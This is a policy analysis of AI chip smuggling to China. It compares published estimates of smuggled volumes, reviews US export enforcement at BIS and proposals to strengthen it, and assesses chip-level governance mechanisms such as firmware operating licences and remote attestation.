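In October 2023 the same authors forecast how many chips smugglers could obtain with a concerted effort. The CNAS version gave a range of thousands to tens of thousands a year, which they later restated as an even chance of more than 12,500 in 2024. In a report that IAPS had published three weeks earlier, Grunewald and Michael Aird gave a median of 5,500 for 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 150 to 200,000. Both papers put the expected number of smuggled chips for 2023 in the hundreds.

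The 2025 median is eleven times the 2023 forecast for the same year. The forecast assumed that smugglers would try to operate on a large scale, while the later estimate allowed for the chance that they did not. That difference alone should have made the later figure smaller.

The increase comes mostly from the shell-company pathway. IAPS had expected shell companies to bring in about 1,500 chips in 2025 and cloud companies to bring in 14,000. In the later model, the midpoint is nearly 80 times as high for shell companies and between four and five times as high for cloud companies. The estimates rose because reporters had found a much busier market than expected. That is a sound reason to revise them, but the size of the change shows how little was known at either date. The forecast did allow for an increase this large, since the simulated results in the 2023 CNAS paper ranged from hundreds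 to hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

The median matters much less to the case for better enforcement than it does for judging how far smuggling has already undone the controls. Even 14,000 chips, the estimate based on the press average, would far exceed the tens or hundreds a year to which Fist and Grunewald had hoped to limit smuggling.

### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

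Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips provided 1 to 40 percent of the capacity for training AI models that China added in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. For inference, or running a finished model for its users, they estimated 1 to 30 percent, with a median of 6 percent. These ranges reflect the full 90 percent interval of the estimate of how many chips were smuggled. In CNAS's web summary, Grunewald and Fist misleadingly present them as what would follow if the true number of chips were close to the median.

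The comparison needs a figure for everything else that China acquired, and the authors include three sources:

- Nvidia lawfully shipped one million H20s, according to Reuters.
- TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, produced two to three million processor dies for Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies, and the authors assume that 75 percent survive packaging, which gives 750,000 to 1.125 million finished chips.
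- SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, produced more Ascend chips for Huawei. The authors estimated the number from reports on its factory capacity and the proportion of usable chips.

They also had to assume how much of a chip's top speed a developer can use in practice. For training, they assumed 40 percent for the H100 and the Ascend 910C and 60 percent for the H20. For inference, they assumed 12 percent for the H100 and the Ascend 910C and 80 percent for the H20. The H20's advantage in inference explains why smuggled chips make up a smaller share for inference than for training.

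The training figure depends most on Huawei's output. It is based on all the chips that Huawei could have made from the TSMC dies, although Huawei may have kept many dies in storage. An Epoch AI article on China's computing power reported that in 2024 Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, a weaker chip with a single die. Using this number for Huawei's output and keeping the other assumptions raises the smuggled share of training capacity from 10 percent to nearly a third. This rough calculation treats one H100 as equal to seven H20s or two to three Huawei chips.

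Grunewald had given a higher range shortly before the CNAS paper came out. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* quotes his estimate that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's training capacity in 2024. A different view of Huawei's production could explain the change, although he may also have revised other inputs. The same Epoch AI article mentions only "tens of thousands" of smuggled chips in 2024, which would lower the share further.

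### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The first major test of the CNAS paper came six weeks later, when the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported that at least $1 billion of chips had been smuggled in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Its reporters examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people with direct knowledge of the deals. The most sought-after chip was the B200, which is newer and more powerful than the H100.

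Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips. At that pace smugglers would bring in 96,000 a year, and the newspaper saw only part of the trade. Sales contracts are much better evidence of quantity than online listings, so this finding makes a six-figure total for 2025 quite believable. It is weaker evidence about 2024, because the loss of the H20 gave Chinese buyers a new reason to turn to smugglers in those three months, and demand may have been unusually high.

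Prosecutors then alleged a far larger operation. On 19 March 2026, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two colleagues, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from the British research institute BISI. Prosecutors allege that the three diverted servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, and used forged documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. The case involves about $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI equates to about 80,000 chips.

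The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Supermicro sold to a front company. The indictment explicitly identifies only $510 million worth as having gone to China, all in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that most of the front company's orders went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth did. These allegations have not been proven in court.

A few days later the authorities arrested three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, according to BISI. At eight chips per server, that would be 6,000 chips. Some orders fail, so it would be wrong to include all 6,000 in a total for chips that reached China.

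Indictments usually name products, dates and routes, which makes them the most detailed evidence available. But they come late and cover only the people who were caught. The Supermicro arrests came about a year after the shipments of April and May 2025, so prosecutors may still bring cases that change what is known about smuggling in 2024. Adding the $2.5 billion to the Financial Times' $1 billion could count some of the same servers twice, because the newspaper found Supermicro servers on the black market in the same months.

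The large cases suggest that the CNAS model gave too much weight to small shell companies, at least for 2025. The Supermicro front company and Megaspeed bought more than four-fifths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and the other ten cases come to about 29,000 chips. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud provider whose data centres appear to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. The two companies' bulk purchases look more like the cloud-company pathway, to which the model gave a one-in-five chance.

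### Later estimates

Epoch AI published the most thorough later estimate in April 2026. It estimated that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing performance of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

They estimated the total in two ways. The first method used resale. They multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold, as the CNAS report had done, and got a median of 700,000. The second used diversion. They added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, reduced that count to allow for false or overstated allegations, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000.

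The diversion side is the more useful check because it does not depend on the volume per seller, but it depends heavily on another guess, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI puts this share at about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives its range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. The combined interval also looks too precise because the researchers averaged random draws from the two sides, which narrows the range. Its lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either side.

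ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, included a smuggling estimate for 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Its analyst Aqib Zakaria projected the estimate from the CNAS figure for 2024. The table uses Epoch AI's summary of the three estimates, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | None |
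| ChinaTalk | None | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not fully independent. Any error in the CNAS estimate carries over to ChinaTalk's figure, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the same ranges for 2024. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for feedback. Only the diversion evidence provides a partly independent check. It supports a total in the hundreds of thousands for 2024 and 2025 combined, mostly because of the large cases in 2025. For 2024 alone, tens of thousands of chips seems well supported, while more than 100,000 is plausible but unproven.

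Other researchers have studied smuggling routes rather than the total number of chips smuggled. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* identifies 11 tactics across four stages of smuggling and concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect. Listing these tactics does not establish how often smugglers use them. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including universities and research institutes. Researchers can use such records to identify buyers who never appear on an online marketplace, but not private companies that publish nothing about their purchases.

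### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track, Quartz reported in 2025. But Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary of commerce, told lawmakers that diversion is happening and called it "a fact."

Huang's argument about weight applies to Nvidia's largest systems, but sellers on the Chinese websites were offering single cards and eight-chip servers, which are far easier to move. Inspections may also fail to reveal that servers are missing. According to Allen, smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put the copies on other machines.

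The narrower claim that little diversion has been proved so far is easier to defend. The only quantity that Epoch AI attributes to a plea deal in its list is 1,776 chips, little more than 1 percent of the CNAS median for 2024. But prosecutors prove only what they choose to charge and can document. BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia when the CNAS paper came out, so the list of proven cases would probably be short whether smugglers had moved 10,000 chips or several hundred thousand.

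## Enforcing export controls with a small agency

In the Malaysian case, the seller had several chances to notice that something was wrong with the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. Asking about the shell company's owners, accounts or customers would probably have shown that it had little real business. The seller could also have asked the Malaysian data centre how long the customer had rented the space and whether there was enough power for about 300 servers of eight chips each.

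An inspection in the first few weeks would have found the servers in place, but a second visit a few months later would have found them gone. The seller might also have wondered why a customer with so much equipment never asked for repairs. Grunewald and Fist mention a lack of maintenance requests as a warning sign that a cloud company may be smuggling.

BIS had much less information, without even a licence application to review. No one was required to tell the agency when the chips were moved again, so to catch the diversion it would have needed a tip, or a spot check followed by a return visit. Customs forms might not have helped either, since smugglers often label such shipments as tea or toys.

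### What BIS has to work with

Grunewald and Fist put the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement budget at about $55 million in 2024. This is probably too low. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) gives $86 million for enforcement that year, and their figure matches only the defence-related part, $54.7 million. Grunewald and Fist also count six export control officers, who check on buyers abroad, for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

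The difference weakens the paper's claim that smugglers can spend more than fifteen times as much as BIS. Grunewald and Fist assume that smugglers sell 100,000 chips a year at 30 percent above a price of $30,000, which gives a gross profit of $900 million, about ten times an enforcement budget of $86 million. Smugglers also have to pay for freight and presumably want to keep some of the profit. But BIS is still badly outmatched, because its budget must also cover every other controlled product.

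Its agents are overloaded too. According to the budget request, each field agent handles 23 cases on average, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handle six to ten.

BIS has grown since then. Kessler (2026) gave Congress the 2026 enforcement figures in *FY27 BIS Budget*, and the House Appropriations Committee gives the total budget.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
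| Total BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $122 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 |
| Enforcement staff abroad | 12 (mid-2025) | 25 |

Kessler still described the resources as "spread too thin", and the administration has asked for $301 million for enforcement in 2027. The Atlantic reported in November 2026 that BIS had fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. The figures for staff abroad may not all count the same jobs.

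The Atlantic also reported that the Commerce Department had moved some of these agents to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's security detail, where former officials said three or four served at a time. The department confirmed temporary assignments and cited threats against Lutnick. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left over 18 months, including experts in semiconductors and enforcement. A larger budget does little for chip enforcement if the department loses experienced investigators or gives them other work.

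BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, and export control officers abroad carried out about 88 percent of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Twelve officers would have averaged about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days, covering all controlled goods. That leaves little time to return to a data centre and see whether the servers are still there.

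Staff numbers don't explain every enforcement failure. The Commerce and Justice departments say they began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, in 2024, and that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports that BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had favoured the listing for months but the decision belonged to Commerce. If he is right, more agents would not have shortened that part of the delay.

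### Stronger checks by sellers

Of the six recommendations in the 2025 CNAS paper, only location verification needs a new feature in the chip. The first of the other five is for Nvidia, server makers and distributors to check their buyers more carefully, which needs no new law. Companies would share detailed plans confidentially with BIS and congressional committees, and BIS would periodically verify that they were carrying them out.

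Some companies already do more than the law requires. The Semiconductor Industry Association has listed extra measures that members took against smuggling to Russia, including verifying customers' addresses, forbidding resale by contract and auditing distributors. But it did not say which members had taken which measures. Grunewald and Fist doubt that such measures will reduce smuggling dramatically, because most of it probably happens after distributors have sold the chips. They want Nvidia to require similar checks from its partners and stop supplying any that refuse.

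Exporters would bear most of the cost, which the paper does not estimate. The paper notes that Nvidia earned $30 billion in fiscal 2024 and could sell to American customers the chips it withholds from suspicious buyers in Asia. This argument works for Nvidia as long as demand exceeds supply, but it is less convincing for a small distributor in Singapore or Malaysia whose customers are all in the region.

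Due diligence also fails when the seller's own staff want the deal to go through. One smuggler told The Information that he got thousands of chips from companies like Dell and Supermicro through "strong personal relationships" with sales representatives. If the later charges against a Supermicro co-founder are true, that case was much worse, because senior people helped deceive the auditors. A voluntary system therefore needs outside checks, and BIS is responsible for them.

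### Notifying BIS when chips move

Under the second proposal, BIS would require owners to report when more than 100 controlled chips change owner or location abroad. This is a scaled-down version of the chip registry in the 2023 CNAS paper. Grunewald and Fist drafted the rule, modelling it on an existing one for thermal imaging cameras. They believe BIS could adopt it under its current powers.

The previous owner would send BIS a spreadsheet listing each item's serial number, new owner, new address and the dates of the move. BIS would keep the reports in a database. In the Malaysian case, the company that sold the servers to the shell company would have reported the sale and the data centre's address. The shell company presumably would not have reported the shipment to China, but BIS would have known where 2,400 chips were supposed to be. An inspector who found the room empty would have had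 evidence of a violation without tracing the servers to China.

The paper describes a reporting deadline of one month, but the draft rule gives owners until the last day of the month after the transfer. An owner who sold chips on 1 March could wait until 30 April to report the sale. The Malaysian shell company kept its chips in the data centre for only weeks, so they might have left before BIS received the first report.

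Smugglers could also stay under the threshold, which applies to any three-month period. A trader who moved 100 chips a quarter, or 400 a year, would never have to report. That yearly total is twice the average volume per seller in the press reports behind the CNAS estimate. The draft also counts "items" rather than chips. Unless BIS defined the term, a seller could argue that a server with eight chips was one item, which would raise the threshold to 800 chips.

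Grunewald and Fist expect the burden to be minor, because large sellers already track most of this information and small ones have few sales to report. They may underestimate the burden on honest data-centre operators, since the draft counts any move from one address to another, even between two buildings of the same company. They also say that BIS could run the scheme without a larger budget. It could probably collect the spreadsheets, but agents with 23 cases each have little time to read them and visit the suspicious addresses.

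### Help from the intelligence agencies

BIS already receives intelligence through its Information Triage Unit, but mainly to review licence applications, which smugglers don't submit. The third proposal would have the Director of National Intelligence make export enforcement a top priority for the intelligence agencies and set up a joint team of analysts with the Commerce Department. The team could map smuggling networks, warn BIS of shipments about to leave and look into past cases. The Director and the department could do this under their existing powers.

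The paper gives no cost for the team. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. That is more than 300 times the whole BIS budget, so a small team would be easy to afford. The main drawback is the other work its analysts would give up.

Intelligence gathering is perhaps the best way to find smugglers who never advertise online, since BIS cannot easily investigate in China. But classified information is hard to use in court or share with a chip seller, and officials may refuse to declassify it if that would expose a source. The Megaspeed case also suggests that officials can suspect a company for a long time without restricting it.

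### Paying insiders to report violations

Grunewald and Fist's fourth proposal, a reward programme for people who report export violations, needs Congress to act. It is modelled on the programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, which pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of the penalty. Senators introduced a bill to create one for export violations in April 2025, and that July the Senate Appropriations Committee backed a proposal urging BIS to set one up, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025).

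The SEC has paid $2.2 billion to 444 informants. Because each award is between 10 and 30 percent of the penalty, the penalties in their cases must total between about $7 billion and $22 billion. The SEC might have won some of these penalties without help, so the total is an upper limit on what the tips added. The evidence supports little more than the paper's statement that the programme "aided" these penalties.

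The maximum civil penalty on a $120 million chip sale is $240 million, so an informant could receive $24 million to $72 million, enough to tempt a clerk at a freight company or a technician in the data centre. But the informant gets nothing if nobody pays the penalty, so a tip about a shell company with no assets may be worthless. American law against retaliation would also do little to protect a worker in Malaysia or China. Grunewald and Fist suggest letting informants report anonymously through a lawyer and offering some of them American visas.

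Penalties would pay for the programme through a special fund. According to Kessler, BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. Even if every 2024 case had come from a tip, the awards would have totalled $1.6 million to $4.8 million, which is tiny by SEC standards. The fund would depend on a few big cases, so its income would vary greatly from year to year.

Grunewald and Fist would also allow qui tam suits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money. The Justice Department could take over the case or let the person pursue it alone. The suits would be modeled on the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. In fiscal 2022, private suits made up about 70 percent of cases under that act and brought in about 90 percent of the money. Many defendants in those cases do business with the government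 and have assets in the United States, whereas a smuggler's front company may do neither. Weak suits could cost honest exporters a lot in legal fees, so the reward would need rules that discourage them.

### Whether a larger budget would pay for itself

The last of the five proposals was to raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million for fiscal 2026. The increase came from a White House outline of 2 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *White House Wants More AD/CV Duties, Export Enforcement*. The formal request was for $303 million. Congress decides the amount, and taxpayers bear the cost unless penalties cover it.

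Grunewald and Fist argue that they would. They calculate that penalties on 2,100 H100s a year, less than 2 percent of the chips they think smugglers brought into China in 2024, would cover the whole increase. This requires $122 million ÷ 2,100, or about $58,000 a chip. The legal maximum is twice the value of the sale, so at their price of $30,000 it is $60,000 a chip. BIS would therefore have to impose nearly the maximum penalty on every chip and collect all of it. The number of chips rises quickly if it falls short:

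| Price per chip | Penalty | Share collected | Chips needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Maximum | All | 1,220 |
| $30,000 | Maximum | All | 2,030 |
| $30,000 | Half the maximum | All | 4,070 |
| $30,000 | Maximum | A quarter | 8,130 |

The $50,000 price comes from the Malaysian order. The penalties would also have to come from cases that BIS would otherwise have missed, and BIS would need new cases every year. At $30,000 a chip, even the 1,776 chips in the plea deal on Epoch AI's list would not be enough.

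The argument looks stronger when the cost is divided among the new staff. BIS formally requested $106 million for 226 enforcement positions, or about $470,000 each. The maximum penalty on eight chips, the number in a single server, would cover one position. Investigators who find orders of hundreds or thousands of chips could easily recover their cost, provided the penalties are paid.

The enforcement unit's record supports either side, depending on the year. In fiscal 2025 it cost $87 million and generated $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, according to Peters (2026), the assistant secretary who runs it. The year before, it brought in about $30 million, half of it restitution, on a budget of $86 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

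Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, received a $95 million civil penalty in 2025, which was 88 percent of all BIS civil penalties that fiscal year. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Lutnick told Congress agents bring in "way, way more revenue" than they cost. He may be right over several years, but a budget that depends on such cases could easily run a loss in any single year.

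### Collecting penalties abroad

The companies that paid the largest recent penalties had a lot to lose. Besides Cadence, Kessler named Applied Materials, which agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and the German company Bosch, which settled for $36 million. None of the three cases concerned smuggled AI chips.

BIS can heavily penalise some foreign companies. It lists penalties of $1.19 billion against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that relied on American parts. Shell companies are harder to penalise. Smugglers can set one up online in days for a few thousand dollars, and it may own nothing once the chips are gone. If BIS puts it on the Entity List, its owners can start another. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that BIS finds it harder to penalise offenders abroad, but their calculation does not account for this.

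In the Malaysian case, BIS could in theory have sought $240 million from the shell company or the buyer in China, but would have had little hope of collecting it. The server maker was more likely to have the money, although BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine sellers that did not know of a violation. A larger budget would pay for itself mainly if BIS fined the companies that sold to smugglers. Such fines might be good policy, because they would give sellers a reason to check their buyers, but they would be harsher on industry than the paper's reference to fining "violators" suggests.

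Peters told Congress that the present maximum penalty is too low to deter violators. A higher limit would let BIS demand more from an American seller, but would make little difference to a company with no assets. BIS may do better against smugglers abroad by stopping the chips before they reach China or persuading suppliers to cut off the buyer.

### Certified distributors and approved shippers

CSIS proposes to control who may handle the chips. The government would certify distributors and require them to use logistics companies it had approved. Digital waybills would replace paper ones, which smugglers can forge. The logistics companies would tell BIS about any shipment that did not arrive on time, so that the agency could send an inspector quickly.

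A distributor that broke the rules could lose its certificate, and with it the right to sell the chips, even if the United States could not collect a fine from it. BIS would also hear about a missing shipment sooner than under the CNAS notification rule.

But the Malaysian chips arrived where they were supposed to, so the waybills would have shown a successful delivery. The chips left for China only some weeks later. A certified distributor might have refused the order after checking the buyer, but approved shipping on the first journey would not have stopped the second. The CNAS rule covers later moves but relies on the owner to report them, so the two schemes would work better together.

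Using certified distributors and approved shippers together would also cost more. Distributors would have to meet the conditions for a certificate, approved shippers could charge higher prices, and BIS would have to vet both. Small resellers might stop selling controlled chips, which would make the market easier to monitor but leave honest customers with fewer suppliers.

Companies also worry that they may lose customers to rivals if they ask more questions than those rivals do. Grunewald and Fist concede that chip companies have to weigh extra checks against their duties to shareholders, and that nobody knows how the checks would affect their market position. The risk of losing customers is a fair objection to voluntary due diligence, but a much weaker one to a rule that binds every seller of controlled American chips.

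## Building controls into the chip itself

A notification requirement works only if owners report honestly, and BIS has few people to check on those who don't. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposes building part of the enforcement into the chip itself. Designers would put a hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre AI chip, and the module would stop the chip from working for an owner who had no right to use it.

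*Secure, Governable Chips* argues that export controls must be very broad to work on their own, which costs American firms sales and encourages foreign buyers to look for suppliers elsewhere. If the government could stop individual chips from working, it could restrict particular users instead of whole countries.

### What the security module checks

The module lets the chip run only after checking that the firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, is genuine and up to date. Where the rules require an operating licence, the chip must also have a current one to run.

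The firmware check stops owners from getting around the licence check by loading altered firmware or going back to an old version with a known flaw. It also forces them to install the fix when someone finds a new flaw.

An operating licence works like a software subscription key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. RAND's working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), published ten days after the CNAS report, describes a milder variant. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 such mechanisms, this variant would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its performance. RAND compared the idea to Intel On Demand, which Intel uses to control access to features of its processors.

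Companies already use most of the components that these controls would need. An iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games rely on a security chip to prevent cheating. These examples show that firms can mass-produce such checks, but they are weaker evidence of how well the checks would hold up against a buyer who has paid $50,000 for a chip and wants to use it.

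### Proving a claim without showing the data

The CNAS report also recommends that chips support verification, which lets a user prove something about a computation to an outsider. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps data encrypted and out of reach of whoever operates the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains how remote attestation works on such a system. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software at launch and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

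Suppose a developer has to prove that it trained a model with less than a permitted amount of computation. The developer and the government first agree on a program that counts operations. The developer runs the program in the protected area alongside its own training code, and the chip returns the total with a signed report identifying the program. The government learns the total and knows that the agreed program produced it, without seeing the model or the training data. The proof depends on the program counting correctly, because the chip would return a wrong total with a valid signed report too.

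Nvidia's H100 has a trusted execution environment, but it was of limited use for large models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves its main memory and the links between chips unprotected, and that the next generation encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested that generation on a machine with eight B200 chips in 2026. With a good configuration, protection slowed inference by 1 to 3 percent and training by 10 to 13 percent. Poor configurations lost 30 to 40 percent of performance.

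Asad and Grunseid's results supersede a statement in Ansari's review, published two months earlier, that such protection does not yet work across several chips. The slowdown now looks acceptable for inference, though a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training would notice a 10 percent loss. However, they used a single machine, while the largest training runs use thousands. They also assumed the system was secure and did not measure the overhead of attestation itself.

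### One chip, from shipment to a missed renewal

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version of the operating licence that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. Suppose that a server maker sells a chip with this firmware to a data centre in Malaysia:

1. Before shipment, the manufacturer installs the new firmware and sets the chip to reject older versions. The chip also has an identity number that is very hard to change.
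2. The owner sends this number to the regulator, through a web portal or even by email. If the regulator approves, it returns a small file that names the chip, has a serial number and grants a certain amount of use. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the firmware contains a matching public key that can check the signature but cannot forge one.
3. When the chip starts, it checks that the licence is meant for it, that the signature is genuine and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the licence as used and begins counting down the allowance.
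4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If the owner has already loaded one, work resumes. Otherwise the chip displays an error and refuses to compute.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week.

Suppose the owner sends the chip on to China and an inspector finds the empty rack. The regulator then stops issuing licences for that chip. In this design the chip loses any remaining allowance when it is unplugged, so the new owner can use only the licences the old one had saved up, and once those run out the chip is useless. The design doesn't rely on a shutdown signal, which a smuggler could block by keeping the chip off the internet.

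The chip misses its renewal only because the inspector came. A shell company that stayed behind in Malaysia could keep applying for licences and forward them to China. Petrie accepts that smugglers would have to file false applications. They would have to do so at every renewal, which gives the regulator more chances to catch them, but a licence alone doesn't show where a chip is. The CNAS report therefore adds that the government would also need to track who owns the chips and inspect them in some way. Location verification could provide some of this information.

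Short licences limit how long a stolen or smuggled chip keeps working, but existing chips may only have enough secure memory to record tens or hundreds of used licences. Renewing weekly for five years uses about 260 licences. A chip with room for 60 would need month-long licences over the same period, so a smuggler could run it for up to a month after the regulator stopped renewing its licence.

### How much protection a chip needs

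The CNAS report distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings in which a chip might have to work. It uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including a company that only wants to avoid a regulation. A cloud provider that is based in an allied country and has little to gain from cheating would fit the minimally adversarial setting. The Malaysian shell company would fit the covertly adversarial one, because it had to look honest for as long as an inspector might come. A Chinese military laboratory with smuggled chips would fit the openly adversarial one, because it has no American inspectors to fear.

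The second and third settings call for different hardware. A tamper-evident chip shows lasting signs of interference. This can be enough where inspectors can examine the chip from time to time. A tamper-proof chip has to defeat the attack itself, for example by erasing its secret keys when someone opens the casing. Only tamper-proofing helps in the openly adversarial setting, because nobody will inspect the chip.

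Aarne, Fist and Withers propose introducing the protections in stages. Manufacturers would first use firmware updates to put a simple operating licence on chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion. The licence would be an extra precaution for exports that the government had already decided to allow, so the government would be no worse off if the licence failed. Tamper-evident chips would come next and would add to the inspectors' workload. Later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing.

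### The estimate of 18 months to four years

CNAS estimates that leading chip firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. The estimate assumes that AI chips already have some of the necessary components and that firms could fill most gaps by extending those components with moderate effort. CNAS expects tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing to be the hardest part. Firms also have the least experience in this area, because they don't usually design commercial versions of these protections to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

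Other published timelines are similar to the CNAS report's but not fully independent of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives one to three years for secure cryptographic functions on chips and one to five years for tamper-evident chips. It lists the CNAS report as previous work on both. Petrie expected a basic firmware version within a year and more robust hardware in two to four years, but he cites CNAS for the hardware estimate.

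According to Ansari, the CNAS authors expected that after development it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, which makes five and a half to eight years in total. If firms had started when the report came out, the mechanism would be widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032. A later start would push those dates back, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches.

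Ansari's ratings from April 2026 suggest that the difficult parts were still at an early stage:

| Function | Rating |
|---|---|
| Remote attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that resists a hostile state | Requires research |
| Attestation of training runs, secure enough to enforce rules | Requires research |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires research |
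| Training runs that need several governments' approval | Speculative |

"Near-term" means that engineers could build the function without fundamental research. The functions that do require such research are plausible but have no working prototype. The basic operating licence in firmware is the most likely to be available soon, but it offers the least protection.

### What CNAS asked the government to do

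The report's first recommendation was an executive order creating a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards. The group would aim to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. It would include the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, and have a technical panel from industry and universities. The Commerce Department had already invited comments on such technology in October 2023.

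The second request was meant to give chip firms a reason to pay for the work. The Commerce Department would promise firms better access to export markets if they added specified security features. It might ease its policy for some customers in China, or agree not to extend export controls to more countries. The idea comes from advance market commitments, in which a government guarantees a market for a product, such as a vaccine, before anyone has developed it.

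Such a promise costs the government no money, and Nvidia's lost sales make it attractive. But a chip takes years to develop, and the department has changed its policy on sales to China more than once in that time. A firm would take a risk by investing for four years based on a promise that the next administration could withdraw. The government would take a risk too, because it would have to honour the promise even if the features proved weak.

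*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a more limited version of the same bargain. It would reduce the number of chips that buyers in less trusted countries could get under an exception for small orders, but they could still buy up to the original limit of 1,700 if BIS had certified the chips as "High Security". BIS could act more easily on a certificate for a finished product than on a promise about a future one, though it would need engineers who could judge the product.

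The report also recommends public testing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would pay outsiders to look for flaws, and the Commerce Department would allow exports to riskier places only as the mechanisms were shown to work. The report suggests starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips. This may be its most useful near-term proposal, because a prize is cheap, requires no new chip and would test the assumption on which the timetable depends.

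CNAS also wanted NIST to arrange research outside the chip firms, for instance on tamper-proof casings, and wanted American diplomats to agree on common standards with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. When it released the report, CNAS asked leading firms to begin strengthening their chips before the government required it.

### An owner with physical access

Unlike a cloud customer or a remote hacker, a chip's owner can take the chip apart. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, notes that the system is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), which describes a way to attest properties of large models on an Intel processor and an H100, also excludes physical attacks. RAND concluded in 2024 that the H100's protections were not built for such attacks, and the CNAS authors agree that existing technology needs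 hardening.

The disagreement is over how good the protection has to be. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, compares the CNAS and RAND proposals to the digital locks that publishers put on films and music. He thinks the mechanism must be nearly perfect, because one software flaw shared by every chip would let an attacker unlock all of them cheaply. He grants that the iPhone's security hardware has resisted attacks well, but expects a state trying to evade export controls to spend far more on an attack than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

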